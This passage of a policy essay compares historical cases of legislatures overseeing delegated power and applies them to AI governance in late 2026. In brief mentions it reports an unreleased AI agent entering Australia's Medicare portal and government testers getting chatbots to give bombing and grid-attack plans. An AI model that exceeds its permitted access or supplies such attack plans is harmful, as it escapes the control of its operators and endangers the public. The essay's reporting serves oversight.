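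Roosevelt criticised the ruling but obeyed it. He said codes were now "impossible" and asked Congress to extend only the rest of the agency. According to Time's *Recovery* column, the House first removed the power to enforce codes, and the Senate then removed the exemption from antitrust law. The House accepted the change by 336 votes to 31, two days before the Act expired, leaving an agency that mainly gathered statistics. The Court gets more credit for ending the codes than it deserves, because it ruled only three weeks before the expiry date, after the Senate had already voted to shrink the programme.

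### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

During the Second World War, Congress paid about $2 billion for the atomic bomb, although only a few of its members knew what the money was for. In 1946 Congress put atomic energy under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The government owned the nuclear material and the main plants, which companies such as General Electric and Union Carbide ran under contract.

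Congress also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. Few committees in American history have had as much authority over a technology. Every bill on atomic energy went to this committee, and the commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". Its members could see secrets, question the commission and rewrite the commission's powers.

The committee sometimes used this authority well. In 1956 the commission allowed a group of power companies to build a new kind of reactor near Detroit, although its own safety advisers doubted that enough was known to call the design safe, and it tried to keep their advice confidential. The committee's chairman, Clinton Anderson, publicly attacked the decision, and the next year Congress made the advisers' group permanent by law and made its reports public. The reactor's fuel partly melted in 1966, but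 this did not harm the public.

But the committee's main complaint was usually that nuclear power was growing too slowly. In 1957 insurers would cover a reactor accident for only $60 million. Congress passed the committee's bill to add $500 million of public money and free the companies from paying for any damage above $560 million. A commission study that year estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion in property damage, so victims might have recovered 8 cents for each dollar they lost. The commission's staff later prepared a gloomier study, which the public did not see until 1973.

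The committee came to promote the industry for several reasons. Some members stayed for decades, and their importance grew with the industry they oversaw. The same members wrote the laws and checked the results. Secrecy kept other committees from offering a second opinion, so in 1946 the other 513 members of Congress had to trust the judgement of the committee's 18.

By the early 1970s environmental groups and dissenting scientists were publicly challenging the commission's safety standards. In 1974 Congress gave the jobs of regulating and developing nuclear power to separate agencies. In 1977 it abolished the joint committee and divided its work among several others. This took Congress 31 years, but it could take powers from one of its own committees much more easily than from a president, because each chamber can change its committee rules without a presidential signature.

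### Eisenhower's two warnings

Dwight Eisenhower, who was president while much of this system grew, warned about it in his farewell address on 17 January 1961. He said 3.5 million people worked in the defence establishment and annual military spending exceeded the net income of all American corporations. He asked citizens to guard against the "unwarranted influence" of a "military-industrial complex".

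Eisenhower also gave a less famous warning about experts. He said that research now depended on federal contracts, so government money could come to dominate scholars, and that "public policy could itself become the captive of a scientific-technological elite". Herbert York, who had run research at the Pentagon, later recalled that when he asked Eisenhower whom he had in mind, Eisenhower named Wernher von Braun, the rocket engineer, and Edward Teller, a physicist who had pressed for the hydrogen bomb.

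The "missile gap" shows what worried Eisenhower. In the late 1950s Air Force officers, manufacturers and senators claimed that the Soviet Union was building far more long-range missiles than the United States. Eisenhower doubted it, partly because of photographs from secret flights over Soviet territory, but he could not publish them. The Soviet Union turned out to have only a handful. Congress had already sided with the Air Force in 1956, when it added about $900 million to the Air Force budget against Eisenhower's wishes. An alliance of officers, companies and scientists can therefore work through a legislature, as AI companies do with campaign money, instead of going around it.

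The evidence only partly supports Eisenhower's warning about the power of arms companies and military officers. The American nuclear stockpile grew from about 1,000 weapons to more than 18,000 while he was president. However, military spending fell from about 14 percent of the economy in 1953 to about 9 percent in 1961, and to about 3 percent by 2000. These groups were powerful, but they did not always get the budgets they wanted.

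### The 2008 bank rescue

On 20 September 2008, five days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked Congress for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets from banks. His three-page proposal would have barred courts and agencies from reviewing his decisions. Paulson had previously run Goldman Sachs, one of the banks that would receive money.

Congress spent the next week adding conditions. The House still rejected the longer bill on 29 September by 228 votes to 205, and American share prices fell by about 7 percent that day. The Senate passed a revised version two days later by 74 to 25, and the House accepted it on 3 October by 263 to 171. The defeat itself did little for oversight, because most of the safeguards were already in the first bill. Between the two votes, Congress mainly added tax breaks and raised the limit on insured bank deposits.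 The final law included these safeguards:

- The Treasury got the money in stages, and Congress could vote to withhold the last $350 billion, although the president could veto that vote.
- The Treasury's power to make new commitments ended in December 2009 unless the secretary extended it, and in October 2010 at the latest.
- Banks had to give the government warrants, so that taxpayers would gain if the share price recovered, and accept some limits on executives' pay.
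- The Government Accountability Office audited the programme, a special inspector general could investigate crimes, and a five-member Congressional Oversight Panel reported every month.

The watchdogs found information that the Treasury had not volunteered. In February 2009 the panel, chaired by the law professor Elizabeth Warren, estimated that the Treasury had paid $254 billion for bank shares and other assets worth about $176 billion. That July it found that small banks were buying back their warrants for about two thirds of their value, and later warrant sales brought in roughly what the panel had estimated. The inspector general, whose investigations led to hundreds of convictions, also reported that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had let the trading partners of the insurer AIG collect in full on contracts that AIG could not have paid by itself.

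Oversight did much less to control how the Treasury used the money. Paulson had asked for money to buy bad assets, but within two weeks he decided to buy shares in banks. On 13 October he called in the heads of nine large banks. His talking points included a warning that if a bank refused the money, regulators would require it to accept. A government lawyer later gave Intel's directors a similar warning. In December the Senate blocked a bill to lend to carmakers, and eight days later President Bush lent them money from the bank rescue. Buying bank shares and lending to carmakers were both at least arguably legal, because the law defined "troubled asset" so broadly.

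The panel could not compel witnesses to testify, and it had no authority over the Federal Reserve, which had lent AIG $85 billion before Congress passed the bank bailout. In March 2009, AIG announced $165 million in bonuses after losing $61.7 billion in one quarter. In response, the House voted to tax such bonuses at 90 percent, but the Senate never took up the bill.

The programme paid out $443.5 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2024 that it had cost taxpayers $31.1 billion, or 7 percent of that, mostly for grants to help people with their mortgages. Many banks repaid early because markets recovered, so nobody can say how much of the repayment was due to oversight. But an elected legislature did rewrite the programme's terms during a financial panic.

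### Monti's government of experts

Italy's crisis came in November 2011, when investors demanded more than 7 percent interest to lend to the government for ten years. Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi, who had lost his majority in parliament, resigned. President Giorgio Napolitano asked Mario Monti, an economist and former European commissioner, to form a government. None of Monti's ministers came from a political party. The minister for economic development, Corrado Passera, had been running one of Italy's largest banks.

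Nobody had elected Monti, but he could not govern without parliament. The Senate approved his government by 281 votes to 25 and the Chamber of Deputies by 556 to 61. In December he issued an emergency decree, "Save Italy", that raised taxes and the pension age as part of a €30 billion package. Under the Italian constitution a decree lapses after 60 days unless parliament turns it into law, so the measures needed parliament's approval to stay in force. Japan's Diet had no such vote on the ordinances that ministers issued under the mobilisation law.

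Parliament had less choice than its votes suggest. Monti tied about fifty bills to confidence votes, so members had to accept each bill as it stood or bring down his government in the middle of a crisis. Some of the programme also came from abroad. In August 2011 the head of the European Central Bank (ECB) and his chosen successor sent Berlusconi a confidential letter listing reforms they wanted and suggesting that he use decrees. Italians read it only when a newspaper published it in September.

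The experts also made a serious mistake about pensions. Some workers had agreed to leave their jobs because they expected to retire soon, and the higher pension age left them with neither wages nor a pension. The government thought there were about 65,000 of them, while the state pension agency counted about 390,000. Members of parliament heard from these workers, and parliament passed several laws to protect them.

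Berlusconi's party withdrew its support in December 2012, and Monti resigned once parliament had passed the budget. In the February 2013 election, Monti's alliance won 10.6 percent of the vote. The Five Star Movement, a new party led by a comedian, won 25.6 percent after campaigning against the political establishment. Italy's economy had shrunk by about 3 percent in 2012. Its borrowing costs had fallen, in good part because the ECB promised that July to do whatever was needed to save the euro.

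Parliament could see what Monti's government did, question it and dismiss it, so this was delegation. The weak point was that nearly all the large parties supported him, and for a year many voters who opposed the cuts had few representatives who would speak against them.

### The nine cases side by side

In the table, "could reverse decisions" means that the legislature could do so in practice, not only on paper. "Elites" are the people whose support rulers relied on, such as officers, party leaders and business owners.

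| Case | Legislature stayed open? | Could get information? | Could reverse decisions? | End date? | Elites divided? | Rulers needed public cooperation? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1931–45 | Yes | Partly | Hardly, after 1938 | No | Partly | Yes | Diet recovered its powers after defeat |
| Brazil, 1964–85 | Mostly | Little | No | Yes, but the army overrode it | More from the 1970s | Some | Civilian president after 21 years |
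| Argentina, 1966–73 | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Elections, then another coup in 1976 |
| South Korea, 1961–87 | Closed three times | Little | Rarely | Yes, but Park changed it | Little before 1979 | Yes | Direct presidential election after 26 years |
| Chile, 1973–90 | No | No | No | Yes, a referendum in 1988 | By 1988 | Little | Elections, under the junta's rules |
| NRA, 1933–35 | Yes | Yes, with delays | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Court struck down the codes and Congress let them go |
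| Atomic energy, 1946–77 | Yes | Yes, for 18 members | Yes | No | Little before the late 1960s | Little | Committee promoted the industry until Congress abolished it |
| Bank rescue, 2008–10 | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Little | Programme ended and most of the money came back |
| Monti, 2011–13 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, the next election | Not at first | Some | Parties withdrew support and voters rejected Monti |

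A legislature's power to reverse decisions is the factor that best matches whether oversight survived, but this is partly circular, because that power is most of what people mean by surviving oversight.

Neither an open legislature nor a well-informed committee was enough to preserve elected oversight. Japan's Diet met throughout the war, and the atomic energy committee knew more than almost any other committee of its time but still became the industry's advocate.

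End dates worked when those in power could not extend them alone. Roosevelt had to go back to Congress, and Monti had to face an election. In Brazil, the army's first Institutional Act was due to expire in January 1966, but the commanders issued a second one three months earlier. Park had South Korea's constitution amended in 1969 so that he could run for a third term. Chile is the surprising case, because Pinochet's own constitution set the date of the referendum he lost. On the night of the vote, the head of the air force admitted the defeat to reporters before the government did.

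Divisions among elites helped elected oversight in Chile, in Brazil and in the fight over the NRA codes. But in Argentina, deep divisions among officers and parties led to another coup. Japanese business leaders successfully resisted the planners on behalf of their own companies but did nothing for the Diet.

The need for public cooperation has the weakest record as a check on governments. The NRA lost authority when firms stopped obeying its codes, but Japan's wartime government needed nearly everyone's labour and got it by appealing to patriotism and using the police. South Korea's rulers held out against protest for 26 years.

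The table omits whether the armed forces obeyed the elected government, a condition that separates the cases perfectly. They obeyed in the United States and Italy. In the other five countries, officers seized power, threatened politicians or closed parliament on a president's behalf. This may explain most of the difference in outcomes, even if end dates and oversight panels had no effect.

### Why nine cases cannot prove a cause

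These cases are famous because of how they ended, which distorts the comparison. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes found that an apparent link between suppressing workers and economic growth, based on a few fast-growing autocracies, disappeared when she included less famous cases. A fair test of end dates would need to cover the many forgotten emergency laws that had them, including those that governments quietly renewed.

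The table also has too many conditions for so few cases. If none of the six conditions were related to whether oversight survived, and a coin toss settled each one in each case, there would still be a 43 percent chance that at least one condition matched the outcome in seven or more of the nine cases. Matches are even more likely in the actual table, because whoever fills in a cell such as "partly" or "little" already knows whether oversight survived.

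The cases are also not independent. Three of the four in which oversight survived happened under the same constitution, and lawmakers copy earlier arrangements. Congress, for example, modelled the bank rescue's inspector general on one it had created for the reconstruction of Iraq.

A single case can still disprove a sweeping claim. Japan shows that a parliament can keep meeting without being safe, and the bank rescue shows that a legislature can set conditions in an emergency. Neither case shows how often an end date or an oversight panel will work.

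### How AI differs from all nine

All nine governments needed large numbers of people to carry out their decisions. The NRA never had enough staff to enforce its codes, which made it easier for firms to ignore them. Software could check every advertised price in the country each night, so a tailor who charged 35 cents would be unlikely to escape notice. Refusing to cooperate would then protect people less. Governments have not gone that far, but Robodebt showed how few officials an automated scheme needs.

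Ownership is also different. The American government owned the nuclear material and most of the plants in 1946, so Congress could learn about them through an agency it had created. Private companies own the leading AI models, and an agency that buys access may know little about how they work. Congress had a strong position in 2008 because banks needed public money, whereas frontier developers get most of their money from investors and customers. They do depend on governments for electricity, export licences and contracts, so a legislature that controls those decisions can bargain with them. Private ownership also helps overseers in one way, because rival companies criticise each other in public, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission had no rival at home.

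Speed makes every kind of review harder. The NRA codes operated for almost two years before the Supreme Court ruled on them. Even the fast-working panel on the bank rescue published its first report about ten weeks after the law passed. A similar panel would probably not have reported on the GPT-5.6 delay until it was over.

Some AI decisions also cannot be reversed. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, as Amazon did in December 2026, no legislature can recall the copies. By contrast, Congress could stop enforcing a price code, and a government can shut a reactor and count its fuel.

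## Conditions that let elected bodies keep or regain control

End dates, courts and divided elites each helped elected bodies in some of the historical cases, but nine cases are too few to show how reliably these conditions help. American politics at the end of 2026 provides newer evidence on them and on other conditions, such as outside audits of companies, that the older cases hardly tested.

### Elections

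Elections let voters remove people who bypassed a legislature or allowed it to be bypassed, and they determine who runs its committees. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, with a House margin of at least 259 to 173, according to Lau and colleagues. In October, senior House Democrats had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and any cases of AI acting in unintended ways. From January the party will be able to compel testimony, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026).

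Polls suggest that voters wanted more control of AI. In September, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites polls in which 57 percent favoured immediate federal regulation and 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. This support may be shallow, though, because respondents give up nothing by agreeing with a pollster and few would expect slower AI development to hurt them personally.

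It is less clear whether AI decided many votes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) says data centres were not the most crucial issue, and voters in another survey named the economy, health care and the war with Iran, according to News India Times' *Voters punish Trump with historic swing to Democrats; Ramaswamy defeated in Ohio* (2026). These results are compatible if most voters disliked the AI industry but had bigger reasons to vote against Republicans.

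Ballot measures are better evidence because they ask one question and the answer is binding. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that voters approved 40 of 41 measures limiting data centres. In its August survey of 1,000 adults, opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48 percent to 25, and the link remained after adjusting for party and ideology. Still, some people may have chosen a Democrat first and then adopted the candidate's view of data centres. The measures also concern water, noise and electricity bills, so the results show little about how voters want frontier models to be supervised.

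The new Democratic majority has many plans for AI but agrees on little. Representative Lori Trahan wants independent experts to test leading models, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence. Democrats haven't settled whether a federal law should override state laws, or whether Congress needs a new AI committee. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House chairs oppose a select panel because it would take work from their own committees. That motive is self-interested, but the example of the atomic energy committee is a good reason to keep several committees involved.

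President Trump can also veto whatever passes. Even if every Democrat voted to override him, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republicans in the House. Sanders thinks Trump might be persuaded on safety because "he changes his mind every day" (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*). Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill that Congress must pass every year. The parties agree most easily where voters notice the cost. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres.

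Public anger has not always led Congress to legislate. Haven (2026), in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures*, recalls that in 2018 Facebook admitted that a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had obtained the data of up to 87 million users. Congress held hearings but has never passed a general privacy law. In 2023 Senate leaders held forums on AI with company heads and researchers, and a year later they published a roadmap advising committees to consider the subject.

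### Expertise

Legislators need advisers who don't work for the people they are overseeing. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees judging a research programme often had to rely on the scientists who had thought of it and would spend the money. The campaign that followed led Congress to create the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

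Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the Office of Technology Assessment. Its staff brought together experts and interested groups with opposing views, and its reports set out options without recommending one. The office produced about 750 studies and papers on subjects from acid rain to polygraph tests. According to AIP's *On the Edge* (1995), the office's last full budget was $21.97 million and it had 190 employees.

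The office took years to earn trust. By 1977 its first director had resigned and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking it over. Board members had their own aides working inside it. The board then stopped choosing staff and advisory panels. In 1984 the Pentagon asked the office to withdraw a paper on missile defence, and it refused. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) describes this episode as the test of the office's independence.

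After Republicans won Congress in 1994, they defunded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) as part of a pledge to shrink the legislature's staff. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) blames hostility to expertise, but the Federation of American Scientists says too few members used the office. Both could be true, since few members will defend an office they don't use. Critics also said it duplicated other agencies' work and took too long to deliver its reports.

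The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has since taken over some of the work. It published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then opened a science office that planned to grow from 49 analysts to 140. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that company-funded briefings fill the gap elsewhere. Moran says six large technology companies employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, which would be more than 350 lobbyists.

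On 29 October 2026, five House members from both parties introduced a bill to revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) under a new name. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*, any member could ask for help without the board's approval and would get an answer within 14 days. This would give more members a reason to defend the office, though fast answers may be less careful than the reports the OTA was known for. The new office could also borrow experts from companies for up to a year, subject to conflict-of-interest rules. They would know the technology well but might be reluctant to offend an employer they were about to rejoin.

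Congress could reopen its technology expertise office just by funding it, because it never repealed the 1972 law that created the office. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left the money out. The office's old budget was about six times as large, at $37 million in 2019 prices, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. A bipartisan bill now seeks to revive the office, but FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* notes that it specifies no money. Similar bills have failed, and this one lapses in January.

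### Binding law with outside audits

A statute can require an AI company to report to a public body, let outsiders check the report and punish a false one, whereas a voluntary promise lets the company choose what to reveal and to whom. Three American states and the European Union (EU) now have such laws for frontier developers. The Illinois law, SB 315, was the first in the country to require a yearly outside audit, according to Edinger's *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026). FOX 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027* gives the law's reporting deadlines.

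| Law | Applies from | Outside check | Who receives incident reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Not required | State emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Not required | New office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Yearly independent audit | State emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
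| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | European Commission may test models or appoint experts | European Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay |

These reports go to executive officials first. From 2027, California's emergency office must also send the state legislature an annual summary that does not identify the companies. Legislators will then know how many incidents there were but not which company to question.

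California's October laws regulate who may audit AI systems, but who picks the auditor also matters a great deal. In Gujarat, an Indian state, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment there, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For a random half of the factories in the study, the regulator assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a common fund and had some readings taken again. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Measuring a chimney's emissions is easier than judging an AI model, so better incentives may achieve less for AI. Even so, the result is a strong argument against letting each company choose its own auditor, as the White House accord does.

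*Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh 2026) describes two newer proposals that come closer to the Gujarat reform. A House plan by Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs would have the government assign testers to check models before release. Experts advising California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed state-licensed auditors who would continuously monitor the largest developers.

Enforcement has barely begun. New York's attorney general announced a unit for AI cases on 17 November and was still hiring lawyers for it ten days later, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). States have sued AI companies over harmful chatbot conversations, but generally under older consumer protection laws.

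The European Commission can demand documents, test a model, order a company to withdraw it and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. It does not appear to have fined any AI developer under these powers, which took effect only four months ago. Its investigations are slow. It opened a case against the social network X under a different law in December 2023 and imposed the first fine two years later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

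Ordinary securities law has produced some of the frankest disclosure so far. Kornbluh notes that Anthropic warned investors before its stock market listing that it may deploy models whose behaviour it "cannot adequately verify". Companies that sell shares can be sued for hiding serious risks. A warning to investors protects the company from those lawsuits, but it gives the public no right to stop the release.

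### Time limits

Putting an end date on a power Congress gives the president shifts the burden of winning a vote from Congress to the president. To take back an open-ended power, Congress needs a law that survives a veto. To keep a power that expires, the president needs a new law, which a majority in either chamber can block.

Legislatures often renew temporary powers with little thought. The French parliament extended the state of emergency declared after the Paris attacks of November 2015 six times. Shortly before it ended in 2017, parliament wrote several of its powers into ordinary law. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 required the House of Commons to vote on the Act's temporary powers every six months. Members renewed them three times, by 330 votes to 24, by 484 to 76, and then without a recorded vote. But most of the powers lapsed in March 2022, when the Act's two-year limit expired.

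An expiry date on a surveillance power can help a legislature regain control if critics know how the power is being used. Congress passed the US Patriot Act weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It then made 14 of them permanent and kept renewing the other two. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was using one of those two to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. That provision came up for renewal again in 2015, and Congress banned the bulk collection, a vote that critics needed the leaked information to win.

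For AI, an end date would work best on executive powers, such as an official's authority to delay a model. It could backfire if applied to duties that companies dislike. If a federal audit rule expired every three years, 41 senators could end it at any expiry by blocking the renewal. As of December 2026, the June order, the August framework and the White House accord won't come to Congress for renewal, because Congress didn't authorise them.

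### Divided power

Competition between suppliers protects an agency from depending on one of them, but it can also make the agency less willing to listen to them. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic partly because other companies were ready to replace it. Legislators benefit mainly when rivals give them information about each other. They may get less of it because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate testing and incident reports. The body is modelled on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, which Austin points out answers to a federal regulator. The AI companies' body has no such overseer. It might still find dangers that a single company would miss, but companies that set standards together may be slower to criticise each other in public.

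State governments have been the most active check on Washington. Transformer reports that legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026. Levy (2026) found that states were still pressing ahead with regulation six months after the president told them not to, even though the Justice Department has challenged one state's law in court (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations*). Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed his state's AI law in July and said that many in Washington were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Democrats now hold 30 governorships, and three of their midterm winners, in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, took hard lines against data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

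The industry objects that conflicting state laws raise costs and hurt start-ups, as a trade group's state director argues in CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. This objection is weak so far for frontier developers, because the Illinois law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a company can meet all three states' reporting deadlines by following the shortest. It is stronger for rules on chatbots and hiring software, which apply to small firms. Pritzker wants a federal law that builds on state laws without replacing them. Trahan is reportedly rewriting her FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws.

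Courts can force the executive to give reasons, as Anthropic's lawsuits did, but only when someone with a grievance sues. Kornbluh adds that the Supreme Court has let presidents dismiss the heads of most independent agencies, so Congress can no longer count on those agencies to resist a president.

Employees often learn of wrongdoing before outsiders do. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees brought 17 percent of them to light, more than the stock market regulator did. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can collect part of the money recovered, employees uncovered 41 percent. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said they had been fired, pushed out or given different duties.

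Rewards for whistleblowers seem to matter as well as protection. California and Illinois protect AI workers who raise safety concerns, and New York's attorney general asked for such reports in September. But Kornbluh says hundreds of Anthropic employees hold shares worth more than $100 million each, so a worker at a company like that would risk far more than a salary by reporting.

### AI tools for overseers

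Overseers could use AI to read documents they don't have time to read, but few have tested this carefully. In 2025 San Francisco's city attorney used a tool from Stanford University to search the city's laws for every report that officials must write. His lawyers checked the results and proposed dropping or combining about 140 reports. The task suited AI because a lawyer could look up each law the tool found. A legislature could use the same kind of search to find reports it is owed but never received.

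In October 2025 two federal judges admitted that their staff had used AI to draft orders containing serious errors, including invented quotations. Both had already withdrawn the orders after lawyers in the cases noticed the errors. The US House of Representatives began offering Microsoft's Copilot to as many as 6,000 staff in autumn 2025. Staff who used it to help question a Microsoft witness would be relying on the company under scrutiny. To avoid this, a legislature would need tools from more than one supplier, or its own.

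Auditors can also test AI models without asking permission. In November 2026, according to Kornbluh, the GAO reported that its investigators had posed as attackers and used four leading chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, to get usable plans for bombing a target and attacking the power grid, in under 12 hours each time. Such testing works only on models that the public can use, so it would have found nothing about the unreleased OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal.

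### What keeps a bypass going

A programme that bypasses elected bodies can last for years if the public approves of it. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked Americans to choose between hypothetical candidates, and estimated that only about 3.5 percent of voters would abandon their preferred candidate for acting undemocratically. Many voters would therefore put up with an unaccountable programme that gave them cheaper medicine or higher pay. AI companies lack such approval now, which is one reason Congress may act, but a popular breakthrough could win it for them.

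Urgency is most useful to officials resisting new rules when it has no clear end. The bank panic passed, and the rescue law's powers expired with it. Trump describes AI as a race with China that one side will win, but he has named no finish line, so officials can always say that now is the wrong time for a new rule. A statute can set an end point by making a power expire on a fixed date or after a measurable event.

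A weak parliament and dependence on a single supplier make each other worse. Legislators without technical staff may not notice the dependence until it is too late to cancel the contract, so they approve the next one as well. An agency can break this cycle most easily at the first purchase, by insisting on the right to export its data and on contract terms that auditors can read.

### Whether legislatures are too slow

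The EU's experience is the best evidence that legislatures cannot keep up with AI. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models halfway through the legislative process, and the power to fine the makers of those models took effect more than five years after the proposal. American legislators face the same difficulty, and Kornbluh cites an estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before.

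Legislatures can act quickly when they want to, but a president can still delay enforcement. A bill to force the sale of TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, passed the House in March 2024, eight days after its introduction, and a revised version became law in April. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump, whose duty was to carry it out, then told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and extended the delay until a sale went through a year later.

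A legislature can also decide in advance what companies must prove, who checks and what happens if nobody does, so that it doesn't have to judge every model itself. Kornbluh proposes laws that set firm deadlines for agencies and default rules that take effect if an agency misses one. Congress did this in 1984, when it told the Environmental Protection Agency to write standards for burying hazardous waste and provided that burial would become illegal if the agency was late. The agency issued its main rules largely on time. But default rules are blunt, and a bad one for AI could ban harmless models or, if companies preferred it to the rules the agency was writing, give them a reason to delay the agency's work.

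She would also put the burden of proof on developers, as drug law does. This suits models that anyone can download, because no one can recall them after release. But it is slow, since American regulators normally take about ten months to review a new drug, longer than many AI models stay at the frontier. Her proposal to let citizens sue would reduce reliance on a reluctant executive but bring weak lawsuits along with good ones.

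The FRONTIER Act would instead let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order to stop the development or use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring. He could issue an order in a day, but the Act would give this legal power to the official who shut down Anthropic's models in June by a letter he did not publish. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring him to publish his reasons, tell the relevant committees within two days and obtain a vote if the order lasts more than, say, a month. The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a new bipartisan group of House members, plans to assess AI incidents quickly and could advise on that vote.

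Deadlines of this kind have worked poorly in war. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and stop after 60 days, or 90 at most, unless Congress approves. In 2011 President Obama kept bombing Libya past the limit by arguing that the operation did not amount to "hostilities". Ten members of the House sued, and a judge ruled that they had no right to bring the case. An AI developer whose model the government had switched off would have a much stronger claim to that right, so a court could enforce the time limit. But if the government and the developer had agreed on the delay, neither would have a reason to sue.
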